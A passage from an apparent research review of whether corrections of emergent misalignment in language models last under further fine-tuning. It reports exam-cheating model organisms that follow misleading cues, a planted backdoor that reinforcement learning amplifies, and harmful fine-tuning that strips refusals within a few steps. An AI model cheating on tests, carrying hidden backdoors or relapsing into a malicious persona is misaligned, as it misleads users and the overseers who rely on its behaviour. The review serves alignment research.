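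It is also unclear why long safe answers should make a model resistant. In the good-bad-good loop, the model trained on safe advice first, and risky advice still misaligned it, although the rate fluctuated more. If those safe answers were the same long ones, as seems likely, then they were not enough to protect the model by themselves. The order of training also mattered. Rao and colleagues do not offer a mechanism.

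They do report that gradient norms, which measure how strongly each batch of examples pushes on the weights, were lower during safe training than during risky training. They suggest that the model may resist misalignment and need larger updates to acquire it. This is weak evidence of resistance, because differences in answer length could produce a similar pattern, as averaging over more tokens tends to smooth the gradient.

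### Five rounds of unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of misalignment. They trained models to answer harmful requests that the models would normally refuse, and tested them on 1,900 harmful questions. Such a model has lost some of its restraint, but Betley and colleagues showed with their controls that it has not necessarily become malicious in general. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore concern a related disposition, and bear on the misaligned persona only by analogy.

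Their harmful dataset has 390 questions in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal. They ran the repeated cycles on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ORPO, a training method that makes a preferred answer more probable and increases its odds relative to a rejected answer. In harmful training, the unsafe answer was the preferred one. For correction, they used 950 examples from the existing safety dataset safe-rlhf. After each phase, they merged the adapter into the model's weights and trained a new adapter in the next phase.

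The unsafety score is the share of answers that three judge models voted unsafe. Their judgment agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers. A single round of harmful training with ORPO raised Llama's score from 0.35 to 0.76.

Over five rounds, the model's misalignment score after harmful training drifted down, while its score after corrective training drifted up. Its average performance on four tests of general ability also declined modestly. Zhang and colleagues expect the misalignment scores to stabilise after more rounds.

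Repeating the experiment with two other corrective datasets gave mixed results. With 500 examples from the hh-rlhf dataset, the first correction lowered the score only from 0.74 to 0.63. After that, the score stayed at about 0.77 through both harmful and corrective training. The weaker effect of harmful training was not an improvement here, because the model remained unsafe.

The other variant corrected the model with the harmful dataset itself, swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This was the most effective correction, but it did not make the process reversible. The scores after harmful training still fell from round to round, and the scores after correction still rose. The preferred answers in the swapped dataset are plain refusals, so this drift cannot be explained by the model slowly learning to give mildly unsafe answers from its correction data. That might happen with ordinary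 safety datasets, whose preferred answers are often only less harmful than the rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the changes that each phase leaves behind in the merged weights. Corrective training adds a new adapter on top of the harmful one, which stays frozen in the model. On this account, the harmful and corrective changes accumulate, and the score after either phase moves towards a mixture of the two. Corrections and new rounds of harm would then both be something like overlays on the earlier training.

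Another possibility is that the model was becoming harder to change. Earlier research that Rao and colleagues review found that deep networks trained on one task after another gradually lose their ability to adapt. Five rounds amount to ten fine-tuning runs, and a general loss of adaptability would weaken both harmful and corrective training. It would also fit the decline in general performance. The data do not distinguish this explanation from accumulation. A control that went through ten rounds of harmless training before its first harmful one would help separate the two.

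The experiment could not have detected faster relearning, because Zhang and colleagues measured the model only after each complete phase of five passes over the data. In their separate test of dataset size, the effect of every fine-tuning method had levelled off before the full 390 examples. Testing at the end of a phase therefore shows roughly how far the model's behaviour can shift, but not how quickly it shifts. With LoRA, 13 examples, one per category, were enough to raise Llama's unsafety score significantly on first exposure.

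The choice of method is another limitation. ORPO was the most effective method for harmful training, but the related method DPO worked best for correction in the single-round comparison. Repeated correction with DPO might have lasted better, though with some loss of general performance.

### How far the results conflict

The three experiments differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result:

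| | Huang and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base models, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| What training changed | All weights | Rank-1 or rank-32 adapters | Rank-16 adapters, merged after each phase |
| Harmful data | Wrong or dangerous advice | Risky financial advice | Answers to harmful requests |
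| Correction before re-exposure | Until the rate matched the original model's | A full phase of about 700 steps | Five passes over the corrective data |
| Test | 44 prompts, one judge | 8 questions, one judge | 1,900 harmful questions, three judges |
| Main comparison | Speed of return after different exposures | Misalignment rate during each phase | Score at the end of each phase |

The results on bad advice do not conflict once answer lengths match. Huang and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both found that a corrected model relapses. They disagree only about the version with long safe answers, which has a known confound. Length may also have affected the rehearsal priming result, since Huang and colleagues do not mention matching the length of good and bad advice. It could have influenced how quickly all of their models relapsed, but it is unlikely to explain why the longer-exposed models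 relapsed faster, because the groups trained on the same kinds of data.

The results conflict more sharply on safe behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' safety setting, models that had once learned safe answers relearned them faster after unsafe training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model that had repeatedly learned safe answers ended each correction less safe than the last. The first result suggests that earlier safety training makes later correction easier, while the second suggests that it makes correction less complete.

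These findings can both be true, because a corrected model may relearn misalignment faster and still end up less misaligned. Suppose a fresh model takes 30 steps to reach a misalignment rate of 50% and eventually levels off at 75%, while a corrected one reaches 50% in ten steps and stays there. The corrected model reached 50% three times as fast, but a test at the end of training would show only that it is less misaligned. The number of rounds may matter too. Priming could dominate in the first cycle, the only one that Huang and colleagues ran, and a loss of adaptability could outweigh it after several more.

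The amount of correction is probably the most important difference between the studies of bad advice. Huang and colleagues started re-exposure once the misalignment rate roughly matched the original model's, which may often have been soon after correction began, since correction worked within a few steps. Rao and colleagues continued correction for hundreds of steps after the rate had dropped. This may have made their model more aligned than the original, so that re-exposure had to change it more to bring the misalignment back. A test of 400 answers could not have detected this extra alignment.

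This would also suggest why length mattered. Long safe answers give the model more corrective text per example, and shortening them reduces the overshoot. The explanation has to account for the good-bad-good loop, where training on safe advice first did not protect the model. Perhaps that training had little effect because the model already gave safe advice. Nobody has tested this, but re-exposing models after 5, 50 and 500 steps of the same correction would be an easy way to do so.

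The starting models could explain some of the remaining differences. An instruction-tuned model has been trained extensively in good behaviour before the experiment begins, so correction may restore established habits, whereas a base model has far less to return to. Model size is another concern. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models above 200 billion parameters, and its severity correlated with size (r = 0.67). All three studies used far smaller models. Ed and Anna did produce the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, but when it appears unreliably, any single comparison between a first and a second misalignment is less trustworthy. Huang and colleagues repeated their runs with three seeds, while Rao and colleagues report no repeated runs.

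Differences between judges and test questions probably explain less of the disagreement about direction, because each team used the same test throughout its own experiment. But they do affect how much misalignment a low score can miss. Askin and colleagues had a judge model label test prompts by how susceptible they were to harmful answers, and the more susceptible prompts generally produced higher misalignment rates after harmful training. A corrected model that scores zero on eight mild questions might still give bad answers to others, and it would then start re-exposure closer to misalignment than its score suggested.

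## How well different corrections hold under further training

The teams led by Huang, Rao and Zhang all corrected their models in much the same way, by training them to prefer a fixed set of good answers. The choice of method may affect how long a correction lasts. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrected the same misbehaving models by several methods and then kept training them, in one series on the data that had caused the misbehaviour and in another on unrelated reasoning problems.

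### Two misbehaving models

Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from which He and colleagues made two model organisms. The first is a standard case of emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight usual open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. He and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They kept incoherent answers in the total and gave refusals and stray code scores above the cut-off for misalignment, so this rate is not directly comparable with the rates Betley and colleagues reported.

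The second organism cheats on multiple-choice exams. It was trained on 2,000 questions, 80% of which had a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed endorsement or a fake line of grading code. In the training answers, the model notices the cue partway through its reasoning, decides to follow it and gives the wrong option. He et al. measure this with an exploit rate. Among the questions a model answers correctly without a cue, this is the share where it gives the cued wrong option when the cue is there.

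The exploit rate, or how often GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading cues, rose from 26.1% to 70.3% after this training. By contrast, before training the model almost never gave malicious answers to the open questions. This difference in baselines affects how to interpret later results, because the two models would behave very differently if a correction wore off.

### Imitation, reinforcement and recovery

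In supervised correction, the model learns to imitate good answers. For the cheating model, He and colleagues targeted the fault directly, using 1,000 new questions that contained misleading cues, paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model has no such trigger, so they corrected it with 500 general questions, for example about reporting tax fraud or handling a relationship, with answers written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This set worked better than samples of the same size from two established safety datasets.

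GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader gives each one a reward r. Training then uses each answer's advantage over its group,

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.69. Each good answer then has an advantage of about 0.58 and becomes more probable, while the bad one has an advantage of −1.73 and becomes less probable. For the insecure-code model, the reward was GPT-4o-mini's alignment score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

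A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. This can happen when the model always misbehaves, and it also happens when a correction is nearly complete. By then almost every answer starts and ends well, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start.

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), proposed by He and colleagues, trains a model to recover from misaligned openings. Before correcting the insecure-code model, they sampled 50 of its answers to each safety question and kept those the judge scored as misaligned, about six per question. During training, the model answers each question from the beginning, as in ordinary GRPO, and also continues from two openings taken from the stored answers, each cut off at a random point within the first 40 tokens. The grader scores only the new text, and the model trains only on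 that text. Each continuation is compared only with others from the same opening, so easy cases don't outweigh hard ones.

The motivation came partly from a theory that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer, and partly from older imitation-learning work, which found that a learner should train on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Both GRPO and PEARL can begin with a short supervised warm-up, which affects the results.

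### Re-exposing the insecure-code model

He and colleagues then trained each corrected model on the insecure code again, for up to 18,000 examples. This is three passes through the original dataset, or about 140 steps at 128 examples per batch. The rates in the table are averages over three random seeds. The last column gives the total rise in log-odds, calculated from those averages.

| Model | Before re-exposure | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 | Rise in log-odds |
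|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row labelled "Base" | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% | 3.2 |
| Supervised, safety answers | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% | 1.5 |
| Supervised, secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 14.87% | 16.84% | 1.4 |
| Supervised, recovery from bad openings | 1.56% | 5.12% | 8.86% | 12.54% | 2.2 |
| GRPO with warm-up | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% | 0.7 |
| PEARL with warm-up | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% | 0.5 |

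The "Base" row is almost certainly a control that had no harmful training. He et al. do not explain the row, and in another table they call what seems to be the same model "Base organism". But the row starts at 1.45% misaligned with an average alignment score of 83, the same score they give for GPT-OSS-20B before any harmful training. The misaligned organism scored 66.

If so, this experiment has the comparison that the three earlier ones lacked, and four of its corrected models became misaligned more slowly than the control. The control passed a misalignment rate of 10% before 2,000 examples. The model corrected with safety answers passed it between 2,000 and 6,000 examples, the one that practised recovery by imitation passed it after 6,000, and the models corrected with GRPO and PEARL never did. Savings at that threshold are therefore negative for these four. The model corrected with secure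 code had also passed 10% by 2,000 examples, so the figures do not show whether it did so later than the control.

Differences in starting rate do not explain the differences in final rate. Most of the corrected models began with a higher rate than the control, but the control's rate later rose above theirs. The model that practised recovery by imitation began at almost the same rate as the control (1.56% against 1.45%), but its final rate was less than half the control's.

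The ranking also held up in several checks. GPT-4o-mini had supplied both the rewards for GRPO and PEARL and the test scores, so a model might have learned to write answers it scored well. To test this, He and colleagues had three other models judge the answers. Their rates differed a good deal, and one judge rated 13% of the untouched model's answers misaligned. But with every judge, after 18,000 examples, the control was the most misaligned, followed by the supervised, GRPO and PEARL models. On a different set of 48 questions, the rate after 18,000 examples was 10.4% for the supervised model, 5.9% for GRPO and 2.0% for PEARL. Changing the learning rate during re-exposure also did not change the order for the insecure-code model.

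### Why the corrected models were slower than the control

Erasure alone could not have made these models slower than the control, so something else slowed them, and there are at least two possible causes.

The more obvious explanation is that the correction added protection. The safety questions asked for advice on money, relationships and moral dilemmas, much as the test questions do, so a model trained to answer them well may keep doing so while it learns to write bad code. The GRPO and PEARL models even began re-exposure with average alignment scores of 86 and 89, compared with 83 for the untouched model, so the correction may have overshot. The missing comparison is with a model that received the same safety training without ever being misaligned. If that model resisted the insecure code for longer than the corrected models, some of the persona had survived, whereas equal resistance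 would mean that the earlier misalignment had left no trace this test can detect.

The other possible explanation is familiarity with the code. A corrected model that can still write insecure code already predicts the re-exposure examples well, so each example changes its weights less. Results from inoculation prompting, another method in the comparison, give this idea some support. He et al. trained an untouched model on the insecure code with a system prompt telling it to be a malicious assistant, which reduces the spread of misbehaviour to ordinary conversations. The resulting model had seen the code but was not broadly misaligned, and its misalignment rate without the prompt was 3.43%. Training it on the same code without the prompt raised the rate to 16.23%, well below the control's 26.52%.

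Familiarity with the insecure code cannot be the whole explanation. All the corrected models had seen the same code, but their final misalignment rates ranged from under 2% to over 25%. He and colleagues corrected one model with gradient ascent, which makes chosen text less probable, to push it away from the insecure code itself. This model should have had more to relearn, but its misalignment rose only to 14.09%.

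Training the model to recognise summaries it had written itself, a method other researchers had proposed for emergent misalignment, gave no lasting protection. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 5.23%, then rose to 25.68% after 18,000 examples of further training, about the same as the control. The correction was also incomplete from the start. Far fewer answers fell below the judge's cut-off of 30, but the average alignment score was 63, no better than the misaligned organism's 66. He and colleagues note that they used 500 articles for this training, while the original method used about 10,000, so it may do better at full scale.

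### How much of the durability comes from reinforcement learning

GRPO does far worse than PEARL in the table, partly, it seems, because it had a supervised warm-up that made its correction less durable. Without the warm-up, GRPO lowered misalignment to 0.25%, and re-exposure to 18,000 examples raised it to 3.22%, about half the rate with the warm-up. PEARL also samples three times as many answers per question. When He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number, 24, its misalignment rate after re-exposure was 1.50% (12 of 800 answers), compared with 0.12% (1 of 800) for PEARL.

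Most of the advantage over supervised correction therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, with a smaller improvement from practising recovery. Recovery practice was much less effective without reinforcement learning. In the supervised version, the model saw the same bad openings, each followed by a fixed sentence that changed course and a good answer to imitate. This version was the best of the supervised corrections in the table, but its rate still rose to 12.54%.

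Results on Qwen3-8B are consistent with those on GPT-OSS-20B but less pronounced. The uncorrected model's misalignment rate levelled off at about 13 to 14%. GRPO and one form of supervised correction kept the rate near or below 1 to 2% through 30,000 re-exposure examples, and PEARL kept it at or below 1%. The gap between supervised correction and reinforcement learning may therefore be specific to GPT-OSS-20B or appear only in models that are easier to misalign.

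### The cheating model, and an exception

The cheating model relapsed more easily. Immediately after correction, its exploit rate was 5.9% with supervised training, 6.6% with GRPO and 2.0% with PEARL. After further training on 2,000 examples of the original cheating data, the rates rose to 35.5%, 36.3% and 21.8%. GRPO had no advantage over supervised training, and PEARL slowed the return of cheating but did not prevent it.

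The difference from the insecure-code model probably has to do with what re-exposure teaches. Cheating data trains the behaviour that the test measures. Insecure code contains no bad advice, so it can affect answers to open questions only by bringing back a broader character. A correction can block this spread from code to other answers without preventing the model from relearning the narrow task. He and colleagues did not test how often the corrected models wrote insecure code, so their results concern only the spread.

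The cheating experiment did not include a control model that received the re-exposure examples without first being taught to cheat. Such a control would have been hard to match to the corrected models, because the original GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading cues 26.1% of the time, far more often than any of them did before re-exposure. After 2,000 re-exposure examples, the model corrected with PEARL still followed misleading cues less often than the original model.

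PEARL did not hold up better than supervised correction on every model. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, both had cheating rates of about 7.5% after further training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues attribute this to the corrective data, which targeted the cue directly. That cannot be the full explanation, because supervised correction used the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B and held up worse than PEARL there. Model size or prior training may also matter, but two models are too few to tell.

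GRPO without a warm-up failed on Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25.1%. When a model cheats in nearly every answer, the answers in a group are almost uniform, and GRPO has few good ones to reinforce. The warm-up fixed this by first teaching the model to answer honestly some of the time. The warm-up weakened GRPO on the insecure-code model but was necessary here, so neither GRPO alone nor GRPO with a warm-up is best for every fault.

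### Training on unrelated problems

Most models that people fine-tune after release are never trained on harmful data again. To imitate this, He and colleagues trained the corrected models on 6,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, half in mathematics and half in code.

The insecure-code persona did not return. The misalignment rate stayed at about 0.1% with PEARL and rose from 0.25% to 0.38% with GRPO, which is one more misaligned answer out of 800. The supervised model's rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%, whereas further training on the same number of insecure-code examples had left it at 10.48%. The content of the further training therefore mattered much more than continued training itself.

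This is evidence against the most fragile kind of overlay, a thin layer of good behaviour that covers an active bad disposition and wears away with any change to the weights. An overlay that only related data can remove is still possible. The supervised model's improvement also suggests that reasoning problems are not neutral. They show an assistant working carefully towards correct answers, which may act as further corrective training. Ordinary chat had a similar effect in *Correct, Don't Delete*.

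By contrast, the exploit rate of the cheating GPT-OSS-20B model roughly doubled after the same 6,000 problems. It rose from 5.9% to 11.1% with supervised correction, from 6.6% to 12.4% with GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL. The increase is probably real because it occurred with all three corrections, but it comes from a small number of questions. The test had 200 questions, and only those the model answers correctly without a cue count, so the rise with supervised correction amounts to about five questions per run. The measurement can also vary by several points between runs. The untouched model scored 26.1% in one set of tests and 32.6% in another on the same questions.

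Even if the rise is real, it may not be a return of the trained cheating. The original GPT-OSS-20B follows cues 26.1% of the time, and all the corrected models were still well below that rate. The corrections may have pushed cue-following below the original model's level and then begun to wear off. A rate above 26.1% would be clearer evidence that the trained trait had returned, as would answers in the organism's particular style, in which it remarks on the cue in the middle of its reasoning and then decides to follow it. He and colleagues do not report whether this style returned with the extra errors.

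Before further training, a judge model assessed which answer the reasoning on 30 questions with cues was heading towards. In the cheating organism, a third of the correct final answers followed reasoning that was heading towards the planted wrong answer. After correction, that share was at most 7% with every method and close to zero with PEARL. The corrections therefore changed the visible reasoning as well as the final answer, though a sample of 30 questions can miss many cases.

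On Qwen3-4B, three models with very different histories ended with exploit rates within about a point of one another after training on the reasoning problems. The supervised model went from 3.9% to 4.5%, PEARL from 1.6% to 4.0%, and the model on which GRPO had failed from 74.8% to 5.2%. All three ended far below the base model's natural exploit rate of 19.8%, which does not fit a simple drift towards the base model. The reasoning data seems to have set the exploit rate almost regardless of what came before. It would help to know the exploit rates of the base models after training on the same 6,000 problems. If the base GPT-OSS-20B also fell to about 11%, the rise in its corrected copies would reflect convergence and would not be evidence of hidden cheating.

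### Why refusals may fade when a persona does not return

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless instruction data made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their later work on the first few words of an answer, which inspired PEARL, offered one reason for this. In the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the corrected persona held up better under further training.

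One difference is that ordinary instruction data trains the model to comply but does not train malice. The requests are harmless, but the assistant does what the user asks in example after example, and a refusal has to override that tendency. If the account by Marks and colleagues is right, each competent and honest answer is also evidence of a competent and honest character, so more of them should make the misaligned persona less likely.

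The other difference is what a model reverts to when a correction wears off. Refusal is largely a product of post-training, so a model that loses some of its post-training complies more. GPT-OSS-20B, however, is not malicious by default. It gave misaligned answers only 1.45% of the time before it was trained on insecure code, so drifting back towards that state makes it less malicious. The original model already follows misleading cues, so drifting back makes it follow them more. The same mild drift could therefore explain weaker refusals, more cue-following and less malice, although it does not account for the Qwen3-4B results.

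Nobody has shown that either explanation is correct. Fine-tuning a corrected model on text that no assistant wrote, such as encyclopedia articles, would be a useful test. This would change the weights without strengthening the assistant's good character, so if misalignment stayed low, the corrected persona would be robust to training on more than helpful data. Measuring refusals and misalignment in the same model before and after the same training would also help, since the two findings come from different models and datasets.

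Unrelated training can also revive a hidden behaviour if it rewards that behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a habit of consulting an outside tool that an attacker controlled. The habit almost never appeared after supervised training, but ordinary reinforcement learning made it common because the tool gave correct answers and so earned high rewards. This differs from learning to solve mathematics problems by imitation. Harmless data can still favour the hidden behaviour, so a correction that survives training on one unrelated dataset may not survive another.

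### Training good character before any misalignment

If reinforcement learning makes corrections last longer, it might also protect a model that has never been misaligned. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answers. These conversations made up 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, and the rest was standard training data.

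On 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, the resulting model did better than a model that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and for following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests, which suggests that the gains came from rewarding the traits rather than from exposure to difficult conversations.

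They then fine-tuned both the trait-trained model and a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Professional medical tasks | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
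| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medicine, the subject of the harmful data. On the three tests outside medicine, however, the trait-trained model's scores fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the model without trait training. This is unusual because Mukherjee and colleagues found that trained misbehaviour and its spread to other subjects tend to rise together. Trait training seems to have weakened that link, much as PEARL kept misalignment low while the model trained on insecure code.

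Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so a long run on standard data might have given the same protection. Their test of harmful prompts, which used a comparison model with equal training, gives some indication of whether the traits themselves help. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser. Traits do seem to add some resistance to harmful prompts, but prompts don't change the weights, so this resistance may not carry over to fine-tuning.

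In December 2026, Samyani and Jozdien reported an open replication in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using their own data because OpenAI had not released its training environments. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B improved on alignment benchmarks and on trait tests in fields it had not trained on, and it became more robust to harmful persona prompts. The effects were much weaker in the two other models they tried, perhaps because their synthetic data was not good enough for those models or because newer models have less room to improve. They do not list resistance to harmful fine-tuning among the core results they replicated, so that finding still seems to rest on OpenAI's own test.

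Neither study started with a misaligned model, so they measure resistance to a first misalignment and cannot show whether a correction erases an earlier one. They may still help explain the slow relearning in the insecure-code experiment. If reinforcement learning on good behaviour protects models that were never misaligned, a model corrected in the same way could resist re-exposure for the same reason, whether or not the old persona is still there.

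Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that personas can be entrenched to different degrees. Pretraining may teach a character, a few steps of supervised training may bring it out only shallowly, and reinforcement learning may entrench it. The ranking of corrections on GPT-OSS-20B fits this suggestion. The same would apply to harmful characters, and Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against entrenching one. Wang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can also produce a misaligned model, whereas He and colleagues created both of their organisms with supervised training. A persona installed by reinforcement learning might be harder to correct and quicker to return than theirs.

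## Why a corrected disposition could return quickly

Some corrected models became misaligned again within a few training steps of re-exposure, while others took longer than a model that had never been misaligned. Research on fine-tuning suggests four explanations for a fast return. The correction may hide an ability that remains intact, change only how answers begin, have to counter the much larger influence of pretraining, or leave in place the model's tendency towards particular bad answers. Only the last explanation has been tested on emergent misalignment. The other three come from studies of skills, film reviews and refusals, and may not apply to personas.

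### A wrapper over an intact skill

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks whose skills the researchers had chosen. In the main experiment, a network learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. The network could solve this task by learning to count b, or it could go on counting a and add one.

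When the letter b had been rare in pretraining, the network took the shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small change applied to the output of what the network already computes. They could often locate wrappers in the later half of the network. The network's answers suggested that it could no longer count a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back. A simple linear classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the network's internal activity.

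Jain and colleagues also retrained the network on its original task. It recovered perfect accuracy within 100 to 1,000 iterations if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if b had been rare. A control that had learned to count only b took 4,500 iterations and needed a higher learning rate. The network therefore needed at least 78% fewer iterations than the control if b had been common, and about a third fewer if b had been rare.

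They found a similar pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, one of these models and a control that had never been trained on twists both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 iterations, the retrained model did so in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, and by 3,000 iterations they were about equal. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from very few stories. The training loss is better evidence, because the retrained models' loss fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level the controls never reached.

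If corrective training only adds a wrapper around a misaligned persona, a few steps of harmful training could remove the wrapper. Jain and colleagues warn that training on a seemingly unrelated task could do the same. But the corrected model would not necessarily show savings, meaning that it becomes misaligned faster than a fresh control. If pretraining supplied the persona, the original post-training may also have been a wrapper, and the control would then be nearly as easy to misalign. Savings would appear only if the first round of harmful training had built something new, or if the correction was easier to remove than the original post-training.

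Fine-tuning does not always leave the old skill intact. Jain and colleagues found cases where fine-tuning with a higher learning rate changed the underlying computation. A short, gentle correction may therefore be more likely than a long or forceful one to produce a wrapper over the old disposition.

### Corrections that change only the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. They compared the probabilities that chat models and their pretrained versions gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that.

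Starting an answer with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The pretrained version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but only to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model to open with a refusal, since the model has already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues. Training data rarely corrects this shortcut, because people do not naturally write answers that begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal also gets no practice at recovering from a harmful start, and PEARL was designed to provide that practice.

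Further training can quickly undo a shallow change. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the answer, where the model predicted a refusal but the training data contained none.

In one experiment, researchers penalised large changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer during harmful training, and only weakly constrained the rest. The model then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after the same training without the penalty. When the weak constraint applied to every token, the rate was 86.2%, so the reduction came from protecting the first few tokens.

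The account also explains some of the damage done by harmless data. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the chat model usually opened with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries began without them. The mismatch produced large updates to the model's predictions for the opening tokens, which may have disrupted refusals too.

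Deeper safety training holds up better under further training, especially on harmless data. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model to refuse even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After further training on dialogue summaries, this model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary chat model. Training on harmful examples still raised its rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary model.

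Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why most of the learning during training happens at the first few tokens of an answer, where the model could still continue in different ways. After that, the model assigns a high probability to each next token, and small weight changes barely move probabilities close to one. Their proof assumes that these later probabilities come very close to one. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well below one, so the proof describes an idealised version of the effect.

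Lyu and colleagues also show that a short harmful phrase inserted in the middle of a refusal can turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal, so depth is not the only problem. Shallow training is also avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, with a 2.7-fold gain at positions 20 to 100.

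This account fits refusals better than personas. A refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first word, but bad advice about a marriage can begin sympathetically and turn malicious several sentences later. If a correction for emergent misalignment changed only how answers begin, the model would still continue a misaligned answer once it had started one. Further training on harmless data could then bring the persona back if it changed how answers begin.

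### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment is fragile because models are trained on far less alignment data than pretraining data. They reason that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and that a model with limited capacity compresses several datasets best by favouring the largest. Fine-tuning on new data therefore weakens the model's fit to the alignment data first.

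Ji and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that training on a small amount of new data worsens a model's compression of the alignment data about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end and pulled with the same force, where the weaker spring stretches more.

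Researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first set scored higher at first but fell faster when the opposite training began, before the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that the fall is faster because a more thoroughly aligned model is further from its stable pretrained state and so is pulled back more strongly.

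The theorem treats the model as if it had been trained on all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It doesn't distinguish a model that was misaligned and then corrected from one that received the same data in the opposite order. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular distribution for the data, and because of the cost, they did not test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

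Pretrained models are not usually malicious, so the same pull towards the pretrained state that weakens refusals should help to correct a misaligned persona. Elasticity is therefore a better explanation of why a small correction works than of why the persona returns quickly. By itself, it doesn't explain why a corrected model would become misaligned faster than a fresh one, because both are pulled towards the same pretrained state.

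### The same score with different bad answers

Huang and colleagues derive how fast alignment changes during supervised fine-tuning. In the simplest case, the model's whole answer is one token, which is either aligned or misaligned. Let P be the total probability of the aligned tokens, a the model's distribution over tokens when its answer is aligned, and b its distribution when the answer is misaligned. The probability of token i is then π_i = P·a_i if it is aligned and π_i = (1 − P)·b_i if it is misaligned. Let p be the distribution of tokens in the training data.

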